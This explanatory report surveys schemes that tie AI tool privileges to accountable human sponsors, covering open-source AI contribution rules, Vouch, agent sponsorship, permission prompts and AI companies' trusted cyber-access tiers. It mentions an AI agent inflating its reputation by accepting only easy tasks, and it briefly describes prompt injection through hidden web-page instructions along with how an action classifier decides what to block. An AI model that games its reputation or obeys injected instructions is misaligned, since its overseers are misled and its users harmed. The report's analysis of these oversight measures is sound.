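# AI tool privileges that depend on the accountability of the human sponsor

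## What it means to tie an AI tool's privileges to its sponsor

Some organisations let an AI tool do more when a person they trust answers for it. Open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, apply this to programmers who use AI tools, and AI companies apply it to customers who want their riskier models. Hospitals have long used a similar approach to decide which procedures each doctor may perform, and they now have to decide what those doctors may do with AI.

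If an AI tool writes an improvement that nobody has asked for to Ghostty, a free terminal program (the window in which programmers type commands), the project's response depends on who submits it. The project immediately closes the submission if it comes from a stranger, but can accept the same code from one of the people who run the project. Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, introduced the rule in January 2026 in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026). He blamed a flood of careless AI-written submissions, and added that many of the project's own people use AI every day. Because the code is identical in both cases, only a difference between the submitters can justify treating it differently. Ghostty's *AI Policy* exempts the insiders on the ground that they have "proven themselves trustworthy".

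### Sponsors, privileges and tiers

A *sponsor* is the named person or organisation accountable for what an AI tool does. Accountable here means that others can identify the sponsor, demand an explanation, and impose consequences when something goes wrong.

Microsoft uses the word "sponsor" in nearly this sense in Entra Agent ID, its system for giving AI agents their own company accounts. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Every agent account needs at least one sponsor, who decides whether the agent still needs to exist and what access it should have. A separate "owner" manages passwords and settings. Someone who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor automatically becomes the sponsor, so a person can become answerable for an agent without thinking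 much about it. Although Microsoft elsewhere describes sponsors as human users, a group can also be a sponsor, which makes it less clear who would have to answer for the agent.

A *privilege* is something the AI tool is allowed to do or access, such as merging code, acting without approval, or using a restricted model. A *sponsor tier* is a group of sponsors whose AI tools receive the same privileges.

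An organisation can require sponsors without having tiers. Microsoft's requirement is the same for every agent. Many open-source projects are in a similar position. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 118 with rules about AI-assisted contributions. Of these, 88 require a human to oversee the AI's work and 60 require contributors to disclose that they used it. Rules like these turn every contributor into a sponsor, but they don't by themselves give one contributor's AI more room than another's. Tiers come in when the organisation asks which sponsor stands behind the tool and treats the tool differently depending on the answer. The line can be quite crude. Godot, a free engine for making video games, has announced that anyone with three or fewer accepted changes will need permission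 before working on a new feature. (Godot bans autonomous AI agents for everyone, so its tiers apply to people only.)

### The privileges themselves

Most of the privileges in dispute are older than AI agents. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a *pull request* as a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. The contributor works on a separate copy, then opens the request. Other people comment line by line, and automated tests run. A *maintainer*, who decides what enters the project's code, then accepts or rejects the change. The system depended on changes taking some effort to write, which kept the number of bad ones tolerable. Hashimoto complains that AI has removed that effort.

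*Commit rights* let their holder change the code directly, without proposing the change first. The Apache Software Foundation's *Guide for new project committers* says colleagues usually review such changes after they have gone in, though some Apache projects require review first. The privilege therefore mostly delays the check, and when an AI tool wrote the change, the tool's sponsor may be the only human who looked at it before it went in. A project's committee grants these rights by invitation. The foundation's *Becoming a committer* says a person can do everything right for years and still not get them, because the committee's members decide for their own reasons.

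*Clinical privileging* is a hospital's decision about which procedures a particular clinician may perform there. It follows credentialing, in which the hospital checks the clinician's training and history with the relevant schools and boards. StatPearls, a medical reference work, gives the example of a general surgeon who rings the operating room at night asking to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm, normally a vascular surgeon's job. The nurse has to be able to look up whether the surgeon holds that privilege, because a medical licence doesn't grant it. Even a newly trained vascular surgeon may first have to perform 5 to 15 cases under observation.

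A *permission prompt* asks a person to approve an AI agent's next action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to show one by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying close attention. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that they tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could hardly inspect or control. A user who switches the prompts off gives the agent more freedom, but this is not yet a sponsor tier, because nobody else has judged whether that user deserves an agent with that freedom.

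### Five grounds for trusting a sponsor

An organisation can sort its sponsors by five criteria, which are easy to lump together as "trusted".

*Verified identity* means that someone has checked who the sponsor is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two steps: authenticating an identity, then linking it to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. The name need not be public, since an intermediary can hold it in case of legal action. For example, when a student shows an AI company her passport, the company can later find her if her agent breaks into someone's server, but it hasn't learned whether she understands the code her agent writes.

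A *professional credential* shows that a recognised body has approved the sponsor's training. But a cardiologist with a spotless licence who has not adjusted anyone's insulin for fifteen years, for example, would be a poor check on an AI tool that proposes insulin doses.

*Competence at the task* is the ability to do, or at least to judge, a particular piece of work. A self-taught programmer who goes by a pseudonym might find the memory error in an AI-written change within minutes, even though he has no diploma, verified name or assets that an injured party could claim.

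A *track record* is the documented outcome of a sponsor's past work, with or without AI. It may not be relevant to the privilege requested. For example, a volunteer with two hundred accepted corrections to a project's manual might want her agent to rewrite the project's encryption code, but her record doesn't show whether she can oversee that work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that an AI agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. People can do the same, often without meaning to. Conversely, a gifted newcomer may have no record because nobody has yet let her build one.

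*Liability* means that the sponsor must pay, or face legal penalties, when the tool causes harm. A company director who signs the contract for an AI system that schedules operating theatres may be liable for all its errors without being able to recognise any of them.

Of these five grounds, only competence directly helps a sponsor catch a wrong dose. A credential or a record is a sign of competence, and a record is perhaps a sign of carefulness too. Identity and liability are supposed to make the sponsor check more carefully, and they help the injured party afterwards. An AI company that checks passports can therefore be fairly confident of tracing a culprit, but much less confident that anyone was supervising the tool.

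### What any scheme has to settle

Whatever its grounds, a scheme has four parts: what qualifies a sponsor, which privileges the AI tool then gets, who bears the loss when the tool makes a mistake, and how the organisation takes the privileges back.

Hospitals have worked out answers to most of these questions for clinical privileges. A hospital confirms a clinician's training with the institution that provided it, looks into malpractice claims, and may watch the first cases. It then approves the clinician for specific procedures, sometimes only a few. It reviews the list every two years and can shorten it, for instance if a surgeon develops a tremor. Clinicians can appeal a refusal. Open-source projects have looser rules. At Ghostty, a newcomer qualifies when a maintainer vouches for them in a public comment.

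Policies are most often vague about who bears the loss. Among the rules that Hora and Robbes collected, those of Keras, a machine-learning library, give the human author sole ultimate responsibility for any code. Those of uv, a tool for Python programmers, make contributors responsible for what they publish and maintainers responsible for what they merge and release. In both cases, "responsible" seems to mean having to fix the problem or losing standing in the project, so a user whose files are destroyed by the faulty code still bears the loss.

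An AI agent can take thousands of actions in an afternoon, so a review every two years, which may suit a surgeon, would be too slow a way to withdraw an agent's privileges. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers, which would cancel an agent's permissions, and any it had passed on to other agents, as soon as its reputation score dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious. In Microsoft's system the sponsor can disable the agent, which helps when the agent is at fault but less when the sponsor is.

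### Sorting by the AI or by the action instead

An organisation could ignore the sponsor and set an AI system's privileges by what the system has shown it can do. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend release criteria that depend on the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of the setting. They also want agents to carry proof of who authorised them, but treat that as a separate principle. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish binding an agent to a legal identity from certifying the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further, proposing that an agent's authority depend on whether the safety evidence about it still applies. Under that approach, an agent could lose its privileges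 after an update to its underlying model, even if its sponsor had done nothing wrong.

The other alternative is to sort by the risk of the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. For most plans, the company has replaced the prompts with a classifier that allows routine actions and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The classifier checks actions regardless of the user's experience as a programmer.

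Each way of sorting misses some risks. A sponsor's good reputation doesn't stop an attacker from hiding instructions in a web page, which the agent then carries out using valid permissions. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Tests of the AI system reveal little about whether a customer intends to misuse it. An action's risk also depends on circumstances that a classifier may not detect. For example, a delete command that is harmless on a test database can be ruinous on a live one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so who the person is matters again.

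In practice the approaches combine. Here is an invented scheme for a software project, with two sponsor tiers and two kinds of action.

| | Reversible action (editing a working copy of the code) | Irreversible action (deleting customer records for good) |
|---|---|---|
| **New sponsor** | The agent makes the edit; a maintainer reviews it before it enters the project | The agent may only suggest the deletion; a maintainer decides and carries it out |
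| **Established sponsor** | The agent makes the edit and merges it; colleagues review it later | The agent deletes only after the sponsor and a second person approve that one deletion |

The established sponsor gains a lot of freedom in the left-hand column and much less in the right-hand one. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar pattern, although the reputation in their framework belongs to whoever carries out the task, which may be the AI agent itself. For routine, reversible work, they would grant standing permissions based on a good reputation. For high-stakes work, they would grant permission for one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate.

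Suppose, for illustration, that the AI errs in one action in a hundred, and that a new sponsor catches 30% of the errors and an established one 60%. A second reviewer would catch half of the remaining errors, at ten minutes per action. Over a hundred actions, the reviewer spends nearly 17 hours and on average prevents 0.35 of an error for the new sponsor and 0.2 for the established one. The second review wastes time for both sponsors if an error takes an hour to undo, and saves time for both if it takes a thousand. The sponsor's tier matters only when an error takes between about 48 and 83 hours to undo, because the review then saves time for the new sponsor but not for the established one. If the established sponsor catches 90% of errors instead, the upper figure rises to about 333 hours.

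So the case for tiers depends heavily on how much better established sponsors are than newcomers. With the same numbers, reviewing a newcomer's low-stakes, reversible edits would be worthwhile only if nearly half of them were bad. A project swamped with careless submissions may well have that many bad edits.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views on such schemes. Many open-source maintainers hold that contributors who have proved themselves should have more freedom with AI, because they know the code and have shown judgement. A second view is that access should depend on verified identity and liability, which is the basis of the trusted access programmes AI companies use to offer restricted models to vetted users. Others, mainly in medicine, would rather license the AI system itself, so that a patient's safety does not depend on which doctor is using it. Critics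 of all sponsor tiers suspect that these tiers mostly protect insiders, because the people who already hold the privileges decide who else may have them, and newcomers lose the chance to build the record they need.

People may disagree about fairness whatever the evidence, but much of the debate depends on facts. The maintainers' view holds only if trusted sponsors catch more of the AI's mistakes than other people do, and by a wide enough margin to justify less review. The identity-and-liability view could still be justified as a way to trace culprits and compensate victims, but it improves oversight only if being answerable makes people more careful, even at the ninetieth prompt of the day. Any scheme that relies on a track record also assumes that past conduct predicts future conduct, even when the sponsor earned the record without AI and now uses it to vouch for an AI's work.

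## The view that proven contributors should have more freedom: open-source software

Maintainers who rank their contributors mostly justify it by their limited time. Many are volunteers, and reviewing a stranger's change can take an evening. Writing a change used to take longer than reviewing it, but a stranger with an AI tool may now spend only a few minutes on one that the maintainer still has to read.

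### Why effort no longer filters contributors

The note-taking program Joplin has temporarily stopped taking pull requests from new contributors. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* explains that an outside contribution used to benefit the project whenever a feature took longer to write than to review, and a skilled engineer's change might need only a short look. AI-generated code takes far longer to review than to write, and someone who wants a line on their CV can submit a good-looking change with almost no effort.

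As a hypothetical example, suppose a feature takes a maintainer eight hours to write and one hour to review, and half of all submissions are good. Reviewing ten submissions then takes ten hours and saves forty. Now suppose everyone has an AI tool, so the maintainer can produce and check the feature in an hour, and only one in ten submissions is good. Reviewing ten submissions still takes ten hours but saves only one. Even if half were still good, reviewing them would take five hours more than it saved. Submissions become less useful both because more of them are bad and because a good change from a stranger is worth less to a maintainer who has the same tools.

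Maintainers also used to read effort as a sign of good faith. Hashimoto (writing as mitchellh) recalls that this was enough for his own projects for over 20 years, on the page for *Vouch*, a tool he built in response to the change. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the AI rules of 67 well-known projects and found that, for code, review was the bottleneck maintainers described most consistently. The team behind Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, had received AI-assisted changes that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". According to Linebender, a group of open-source projects, language models imitate hard-working contributors so well that maintainers feel obliged to give the benefit of the doubt, and they write more feedback than the submitter's effort deserves.

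Maintainers need other evidence that someone has thought about a change if neither tidy code nor a long description shows it. Hashimoto (mitchellh) answered this need with "explicit trust management", in which people the project already trusts vouch for others.

The argument holds only while code review is slow and done by people. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* says its strict rules are necessary until the people get better, the AI gets better, or both. If an automatic reviewer could reliably find the faults in a stranger's code, maintainers would lose most of their reason for asking who the stranger is.

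### Ghostty's rules, step by step

Ghostty's first requirement is that outside contributors disclose which AI tool they used and how much of the work it did. When a user suggested naming the underlying model as well, Hashimoto replied (as mitchellh) that he mainly wanted to know whether the contributor had used AI at all. He hopes eventually to require full transcripts that he can match to the lines of a change.

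The January 2026 version of Ghostty's AI policy let outsiders submit AI-written code only for an accepted issue, meaning a task that the maintainers had already agreed was worth doing. Delve's *AI Usage Policy*, adapted from Ghostty's, keeps this rule, but Ghostty had dropped it from its own AI policy by March. Ghostty's contributing guide instead asks for an accepted issue behind every pull request, whether or not AI wrote it, and Ghostty warns that contributors who skip this step are unlikely to succeed. That seems the better place for the rule, since an unwanted feature wastes as much of a maintainer's time whether a person or AI wrote it.

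Contributors must also be able to explain, without help from AI, their changes and how those changes interact with the rest of the program. They may learn this by questioning an AI agent about the code until they understand it. The maintainers will help junior programmers who want to improve if they put the AI aside.

In January Hashimoto promised an immediate ban for anyone who submitted bad AI-generated content. The later policy adds such people to a public denouncement list, which blocks their future contributions and is available for other projects to use. The two current documents set slightly different thresholds. Under the AI policy, anyone who produces bad contributions that are clearly AI-made can be denounced, while the contributing guide reserves denouncement for people who repeatedly break the rules or repeatedly submit poor work.

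Finally, maintainers are exempt from every AI rule, including disclosure and the duty to understand the code, and may use AI at their discretion. Loop's variant of the Ghostty policy has the same exemption but adds that maintainers must validate the AI's output and remain accountable for whatever they approve or merge. Ghostty's maintainers may assume this, but they haven't written it down.

The argument about reviewers' time supports Ghostty's treatment of strangers much better than it supports excusing insiders from disclosure. It gives maintainers a reason to read fewer submissions from people they don't know. The exemption for insiders also assumes that they catch their AI's mistakes, and Ghostty's only evidence for this is their past good judgement. Insiders can also use up reviewers' time. Yang and colleagues mention a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, which runs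 JavaScript programs outside the browser, who submitted a 19,000-line change generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers backed a petition asking the project to ban AI-assisted contributions. Most projects would have closed a request of that size from a stranger without reading it.

### How Vouch works

Since early 2026 Ghostty has used Vouch to decide whose pull requests its maintainers will look at. A newcomer must open a discussion and personally write a short description of what they want to change and why. A maintainer who approves posts a one-word command, and the newcomer may then submit pull requests. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone who has skipped this process.

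The software checks the author's username on each pull request. Bots and people with write access pass automatically. Anyone else is vouched, denounced or unknown. The project chooses whether to reject everyone without a vouch or only those it has denounced. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a fuller set of instructions, includes the same check for issues, so a strict project could stop an unknown user from reporting a bug.

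By default, the power to vouch comes with a role in the project, such as permission to change its code. mitchellh later added a second file where a project can name the people who may vouch, so it can grant this power separately from commit rights. An organisation with many projects can also keep one list for all of them.

The list is a plain text file with one username per line, in alphabetical order. A minus sign in front marks someone as denounced, and a short note can follow the name. The format has no field for who vouched, when, or for what kind of work. The project's version history shows when a name was added, but another project that reads the file gets only the name and any note. The tool also imposes no consequence on a maintainer who vouches for someone careless.

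A vouch therefore proves less than the word suggests. Even people who had contributed to Ghostty before the system began have to apply like everyone else. The maintainer judges each applicant by a paragraph about a proposed change. An AI can write that paragraph, whatever the instructions say, but a maintainer can read it in a minute, whereas a thousand-line change might take an hour. A mistaken vouch does fairly little harm, because it only lets the newcomer submit code for review. Their AI-written code still has to meet the rules for outsiders, since only maintainers get more freedom in how they use AI.

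Each project's decisions matter more when the lists are shared. A project can set Vouch to read other projects' lists and accept their decisions, and Hashimoto hopes this will grow into a web of trust across open source. Within weeks of the launch, rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* described a program that collects every such list on GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to use the scores to approve contributors automatically. If the maintainers of a terminal program vouched for someone only because they were willing to look at that person's work, the vouch could then help the person become an approved contributor to an encryption library whose maintainers have never heard of them. A patient attacker could collect such vouches, much as the person behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool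 xz won a maintainer's trust. Denouncements can spread in the same way, and Hashimoto leaves each project to decide who deserves one and what follows from it.

### Other ways of drawing the line

mypy, a tool that checks Python programs for certain errors, takes a neutral view of AI and recommends disclosure without requiring it. But its maintainers close pull requests from new contributors if an AI mostly wrote them with little human input. Their reason differs from Ghostty's. They want people who will stay for years and understand the code, and presumably doubt that newcomers will learn it if an AI writes their first changes. An established contributor may submit the same kind of code. Members of SciPy, a scientific computing library, have debated a stricter version that would bar first-time contributors from using AI to write code. One reply in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by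 disallowing writing code using AI* favoured closing such requests under a plain rule against low-effort work.

Yang and colleagues report that the Jaeger project, which makes a tool for tracing faults in large systems, instead conserves reviewers' attention by limiting how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. It puts the rest on hold or closes them. Newcomers can still have their work reviewed, and nobody has to work out whether AI wrote the code. Of all the designs that treat newcomers differently, this one follows most directly from the review-cost argument.

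PocketBase, a small database server, went much further. According to Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, it temporarily stopped everyone except existing collaborators from opening pull requests, and blamed AI spam. Outsiders can still describe a problem and link to their own copy of the code. The restriction is easy to enforce, but it also blocks people who have never used an AI tool.

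NetBSD, a free operating system, bars even its own developers from adding AI-generated code without prior written permission from the core team, which leads the project. A developer announced the rule in NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), well before most projects had one. NetBSD presumes that such code is "tainted", meaning that its licence may not allow the project to distribute it. A long record of careful work doesn't remove this concern, because even a careful programmer can't tell where a model's output came from. For ordinary changes, NetBSD's requirements depend on what the change does. Obvious fixes need no discussion, other changes should have a review, and a completely new package needs the core team's approval.

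Every contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line, with which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide forbids AI agents from adding that line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who signs must review all the AI's code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. These requirements are the same for veterans and first-time contributors, so the rule requires a human sponsor but doesn't give proven sponsors more freedom.

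Linux developers also disclose AI use, and have argued about what disclosure is for. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the model's name with a statement that a language model had helped, because naming products gave their makers free advertising. Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, pointed out in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* (2026) thread that not everyone followed the rule. The maintainer Greg KH replied that the project should get people to follow it, because he wanted to know when AI was involved so he could review the code accordingly. His extra scrutiny depends on how someone made the change, and on contributors being honest about that.

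### How common ranking is

Most open-source AI policies give every contributor the same duties, and only a few rank people. The best evidence comes from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, who extended Hora and Robbes's earlier survey in September 2026. They searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI rules for contributors in 245, about one in eight. Adding 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, brought the total to 281 policies. They divided the policies among themselves and classified each by hand. To check consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the labels.

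Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Two-thirds (67.3%) call for a high degree of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code. Only 43.4% explicitly make the human contributor responsible for what they submit, and the rest don't mention responsibility.

Hora and colleagues also counted 188 countermeasures, of ten kinds, against careless AI submissions. The table regroups them by what prompts a project to act.

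| What the measure depends on | Countermeasures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The submission | Closing it (91), requiring approval beforehand (6), labelling it (4), limiting how many one person may send (3) | 104 |
| The person's conduct | Banning or blocking (39), public denouncement (3) | 42 |
| The tool | Refusing autonomous agents (26), adding instructions for agents (4) | 30 |
| The person's standing | Restricting new or external users (9), no longer accepting pull requests (3) | 12 |

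Nine of the 188 countermeasures (4.8%) restrict new or external users, and they come from at most nine of the 281 policies (about 3%). The three projects that stopped accepting pull requests belong in the same category if they still let insiders contribute, as PocketBase does. Including them would raise the share of policies to about 4%.

These figures probably understate how much standing matters. Almost every project already ranks people through commit rights, whether or not it has an AI policy. A count of countermeasures would miss exemptions such as the one Ghostty gives maintainers. A project could also favour people it knows without a written rule. But the figures show that Ghostty, which attracts a lot of attention, is unusual in writing such a ranking into its AI rules.

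Yang and colleagues studied why projects choose their AI rules. They screened the 800 most popular projects on GitHub, found 37 with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to another 30. They then assigned each of the 67 to one of three orientations. Forty accept AI-assisted work on conditions aimed specifically at AI, such as disclosure and a human who answers for the code. Fourteen refuse some or all AI-generated work, as NetBSD does, because they think review can't remove the risk. Thirteen apply their ordinary quality standards however the contributor made the change. Twenty-three projects mixed two orientations, and the two researchers who sorted the projects disagreed mostly over whether one belonged with the forty or the thirteen. The sample included only projects with explicit rules on AI-assisted contributions, and mostly very popular ones, so the proportions are weak evidence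 about open source as a whole. None of the three orientations is defined by ranking people. Projects that do rank people, such as Jaeger, use it as one of many ways to manage the queue.

### Judging the work instead of the person

The quality-first projects offer the main alternative to tiers within open source. curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, holds contributors to the same licensing and quality requirements whether or not they used AI. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a popular add-on for the command line, say that they care about accountability and don't want to police tools. Hora and Robbes found that the maintainers also tell contributors that they are "not here to gatekeep how you get your work done". Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* likewise ask everyone for small, necessary and tested changes.

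Hashimoto would agree with much of this, since he too blames the people rather than the tools. The disagreement is about when to judge the person. curl judges people after reading what they sent, and immediately bans anyone who submits an invented security report. It also stopped paying rewards for security reports, because the money encouraged people to make them up. Ghostty judges the person before reading any code, which saves time but turns away some good changes from strangers. Because maintainers are exempt, their bad changes also get less scrutiny. This approach may also discourage newcomers a project will need later.

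Some projects ask for proof to make the work easier to judge. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors who change its behavior to paste in their test results. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, asks for a working demonstration with every security report. One project in the survey by Hora and colleagues described a policy change as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission".

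Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, tested a more formal version. In their scheme, a project publishes its risk categories and the evidence it expects for each. The contributor's AI agent assembles a matching package, the contributor confirms it, and a maintainer checks it and decides. Fifteen people reviewed contributions with and without such packages. They named the correct risk category in 37 of 38 cases with a package and 15 of 37 without. In a separate trial, another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 packages, of which 41 met every formal requirement. These results are encouraging for people who would prefer not to rank contributors. However, naming a change's risk category is much easier than finding a fault in it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer with a good package could safely spend less time on the code.

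Maintainers who favour tiers reply that someone has to judge the submissions. The webpack project, which makes a tool for packaging the code of web applications, describes unreviewed AI output as extracting work from its maintainers, who don't have time to give every submission a fair hearing. Asking for evidence doesn't fully solve this, because an AI can write the tests as well as the code. Yang and colleagues describe polished changes that came with tests and still didn't do what they were meant to. Bans don't solve it either, because the reviewer has already lost the time and the next stranger gets the same chance to submit.

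The strength of this reply depends on how long it takes to recognise a bad submission. Suppose 300 strangers each send one. If a maintainer needs half an hour to see through each, reviewing them takes 150 hours, while reading 300 short vouch requests at two minutes each takes ten. If a maintainer can dismiss each submission in two minutes, as the SciPy member who would close them without discussion seems to assume, vouching saves no time and makes good strangers wait for no reason. The complaints from Metasploit and Linebender suggest that many bad changes now look good enough to need the half hour. But neither these complaints nor the two surveys, which studied written rules, establish how much reviewing time a project saves by ranking its contributors.

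## The view that access should follow verified identity and liability: restricted AI models

Open-source maintainers rank contributors because they can't read everything that strangers send them. AI companies that restrict their models can screen every request, but they often can't tell from the wording whether the person asking wants to protect a computer system or break into it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore set up trusted access programmes for cybersecurity. A customer who proves their identity and accepts certain duties gets a more capable model, or an ordinary model that refuses less often.

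### Why the request itself doesn't settle the matter

Security work is *dual use*, meaning that the same skill serves defenders and attackers. Both must find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be about to fix the code, or may have taken it from a company they plan to attack. A careful intruder would write the same request as a defender, so even a much better filter couldn't always tell them apart.

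The same difficulty arises in biology. A vaccine researcher may need to know which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies, and so might someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous.

A company that can judge a security request only by its text can either answer, which helps some attackers, or refuse, which hampers many defenders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model, so a company that knows more about the user can safely allow more.

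Checking identity makes the people who get access more likely to be honest, though it doesn't reveal their intentions. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a model for a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, and that 500 of them are criminals. An identity check stops 450 of the criminals but also puts off 1,900 of the 9,500 honest users. The company can help everyone, only those who pass the check, or nobody. Checking identity is the best option if helping one criminal does between about 4 and 152 times as much harm as helping one honest user does good. Below that range, the company should help everyone. Above it, the company should help nobody, because the harm done by the 50 remaining criminals would outweigh the good done by helping the 7,600 remaining honest users.

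The argument for identity checks is strongest for moderately dangerous capabilities. A capability that could help someone start an epidemic might be far more dangerous than that, and if so, verifying a user's identity would be a poor reason to grant access.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Access. An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the firm Persona checks each applicant's identity, including a government ID, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. When an organisation applies, the person who submits the form must also show a government ID and describe the business and its planned security work.

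A thief could still take over an account after OpenAI had approved its owner. OpenAI now requires individual members to have a physical security key, a device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another machine. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set 1 September as the starting date, though the company's help pages gave existing members until 1 October. The ID check connects a real person to the account, and the key makes it more likely that the same person is still using the account. Members who switch off the extra account security can lose their access and must verify their identity again before OpenAI will reconsider them.

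The programme has had two tiers since August, which loosen the two layers of protection on OpenAI's ordinary models: a system that screens requests, and training that leads the model to refuse. Daybreak Blue relaxes the screening. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, whose work includes analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking repairs. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that refuse far less. It is for authorised attacks, such as *penetration testing*, in which an organisation has people try to break into its own systems.

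OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Many of these requests fall outside the work Blue is meant for, so the test understates how much Blue helps with a defender's daily tasks. But because individuals can apply only for Blue, the test does show that proving their identity gives them access to little of the dangerous capability.

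On the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members get the same safeguards as everyone else, while Red members get fewer refusals, according to OpenAI's programme overview. Apart from a few individual exceptions, Red is only for approved organisations, which need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model. So although OpenAI presents identity as the foundation of the programme, it reserves the riskiest privileges for sponsors that also have a business, a security team and a contract.

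OpenAI also says it wants "clear, objective criteria", so that it doesn't decide arbitrarily who gets access. But one factor it weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement and favours people already well known in the field.

### The contract that turns accountability into money

An organisation that joins accepts the extra contract terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. It guarantees that its application is true, and promises that only its own staff will use the programme, and only for authorised security work. It is responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts and keys, and must immediately report any suspected misuse. OpenAI can suspend the organisation without a refund whenever OpenAI thinks this is necessary.

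The customer also agrees to *indemnify* OpenAI, which means reimbursing it if someone uses the customer's credentials to break the addendum's rules and OpenAI has to pay an injured party as a result. The customer must also cover reasonable legal fees. The clause covers "any use" of the credentials, which on a plain reading includes use by a thief. Government bodies that can't legally make such a promise are exempt.

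The addendum then removes the limits on the customer's liability. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard Services Agreement caps most of what either side can owe at the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months. But that cap already excluded indemnities, and customers already had to indemnify OpenAI for any use that broke the agreement. The main change is that the addendum also makes the customer liable for OpenAI's own losses without a cap.

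Suppose a security firm has paid OpenAI $100,000 over the past year. One of its testers misreads a client's instructions and uses Daybreak to attack a server that belongs to a clinic. The clinic sues OpenAI and wins $2 million, and OpenAI spends $500,000 investigating. The firm would owe the $2 million with or without the addendum. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI could recover at most $100,000 of its investigation costs, unless the firm had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately. Under the addendum, OpenAI could claim the full $500,000. OpenAI's liability to the firm would stay capped.

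These terms protect OpenAI much more than they protect the clinic. The indemnity covers only OpenAI, and only when it has to pay someone else. The Services Agreement also excludes third-party rights, so the clinic can't use the contract to claim money from the firm and would have to rely on ordinary law.

Unlimited liability is also a weaker deterrent for a sponsor with few assets. A consultancy with billions in assets has good reason to worry about a $2.5 million claim, but a two-person testing firm would go bankrupt long before it had paid and would be little worse off if the claim were ten times larger. If liability is supposed to justify access, OpenAI would need to ask whether the customer could pay or has insurance, but the addendum doesn't require proof of either.

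### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic relaunched its own programme on 6 October 2026 with three tiers. All of them include its Claude Mythos models and recent versions of Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), explains that the tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards allow.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
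|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| **Red Team Access** | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| **Specialized Access** | Authorised attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids and flight operating systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

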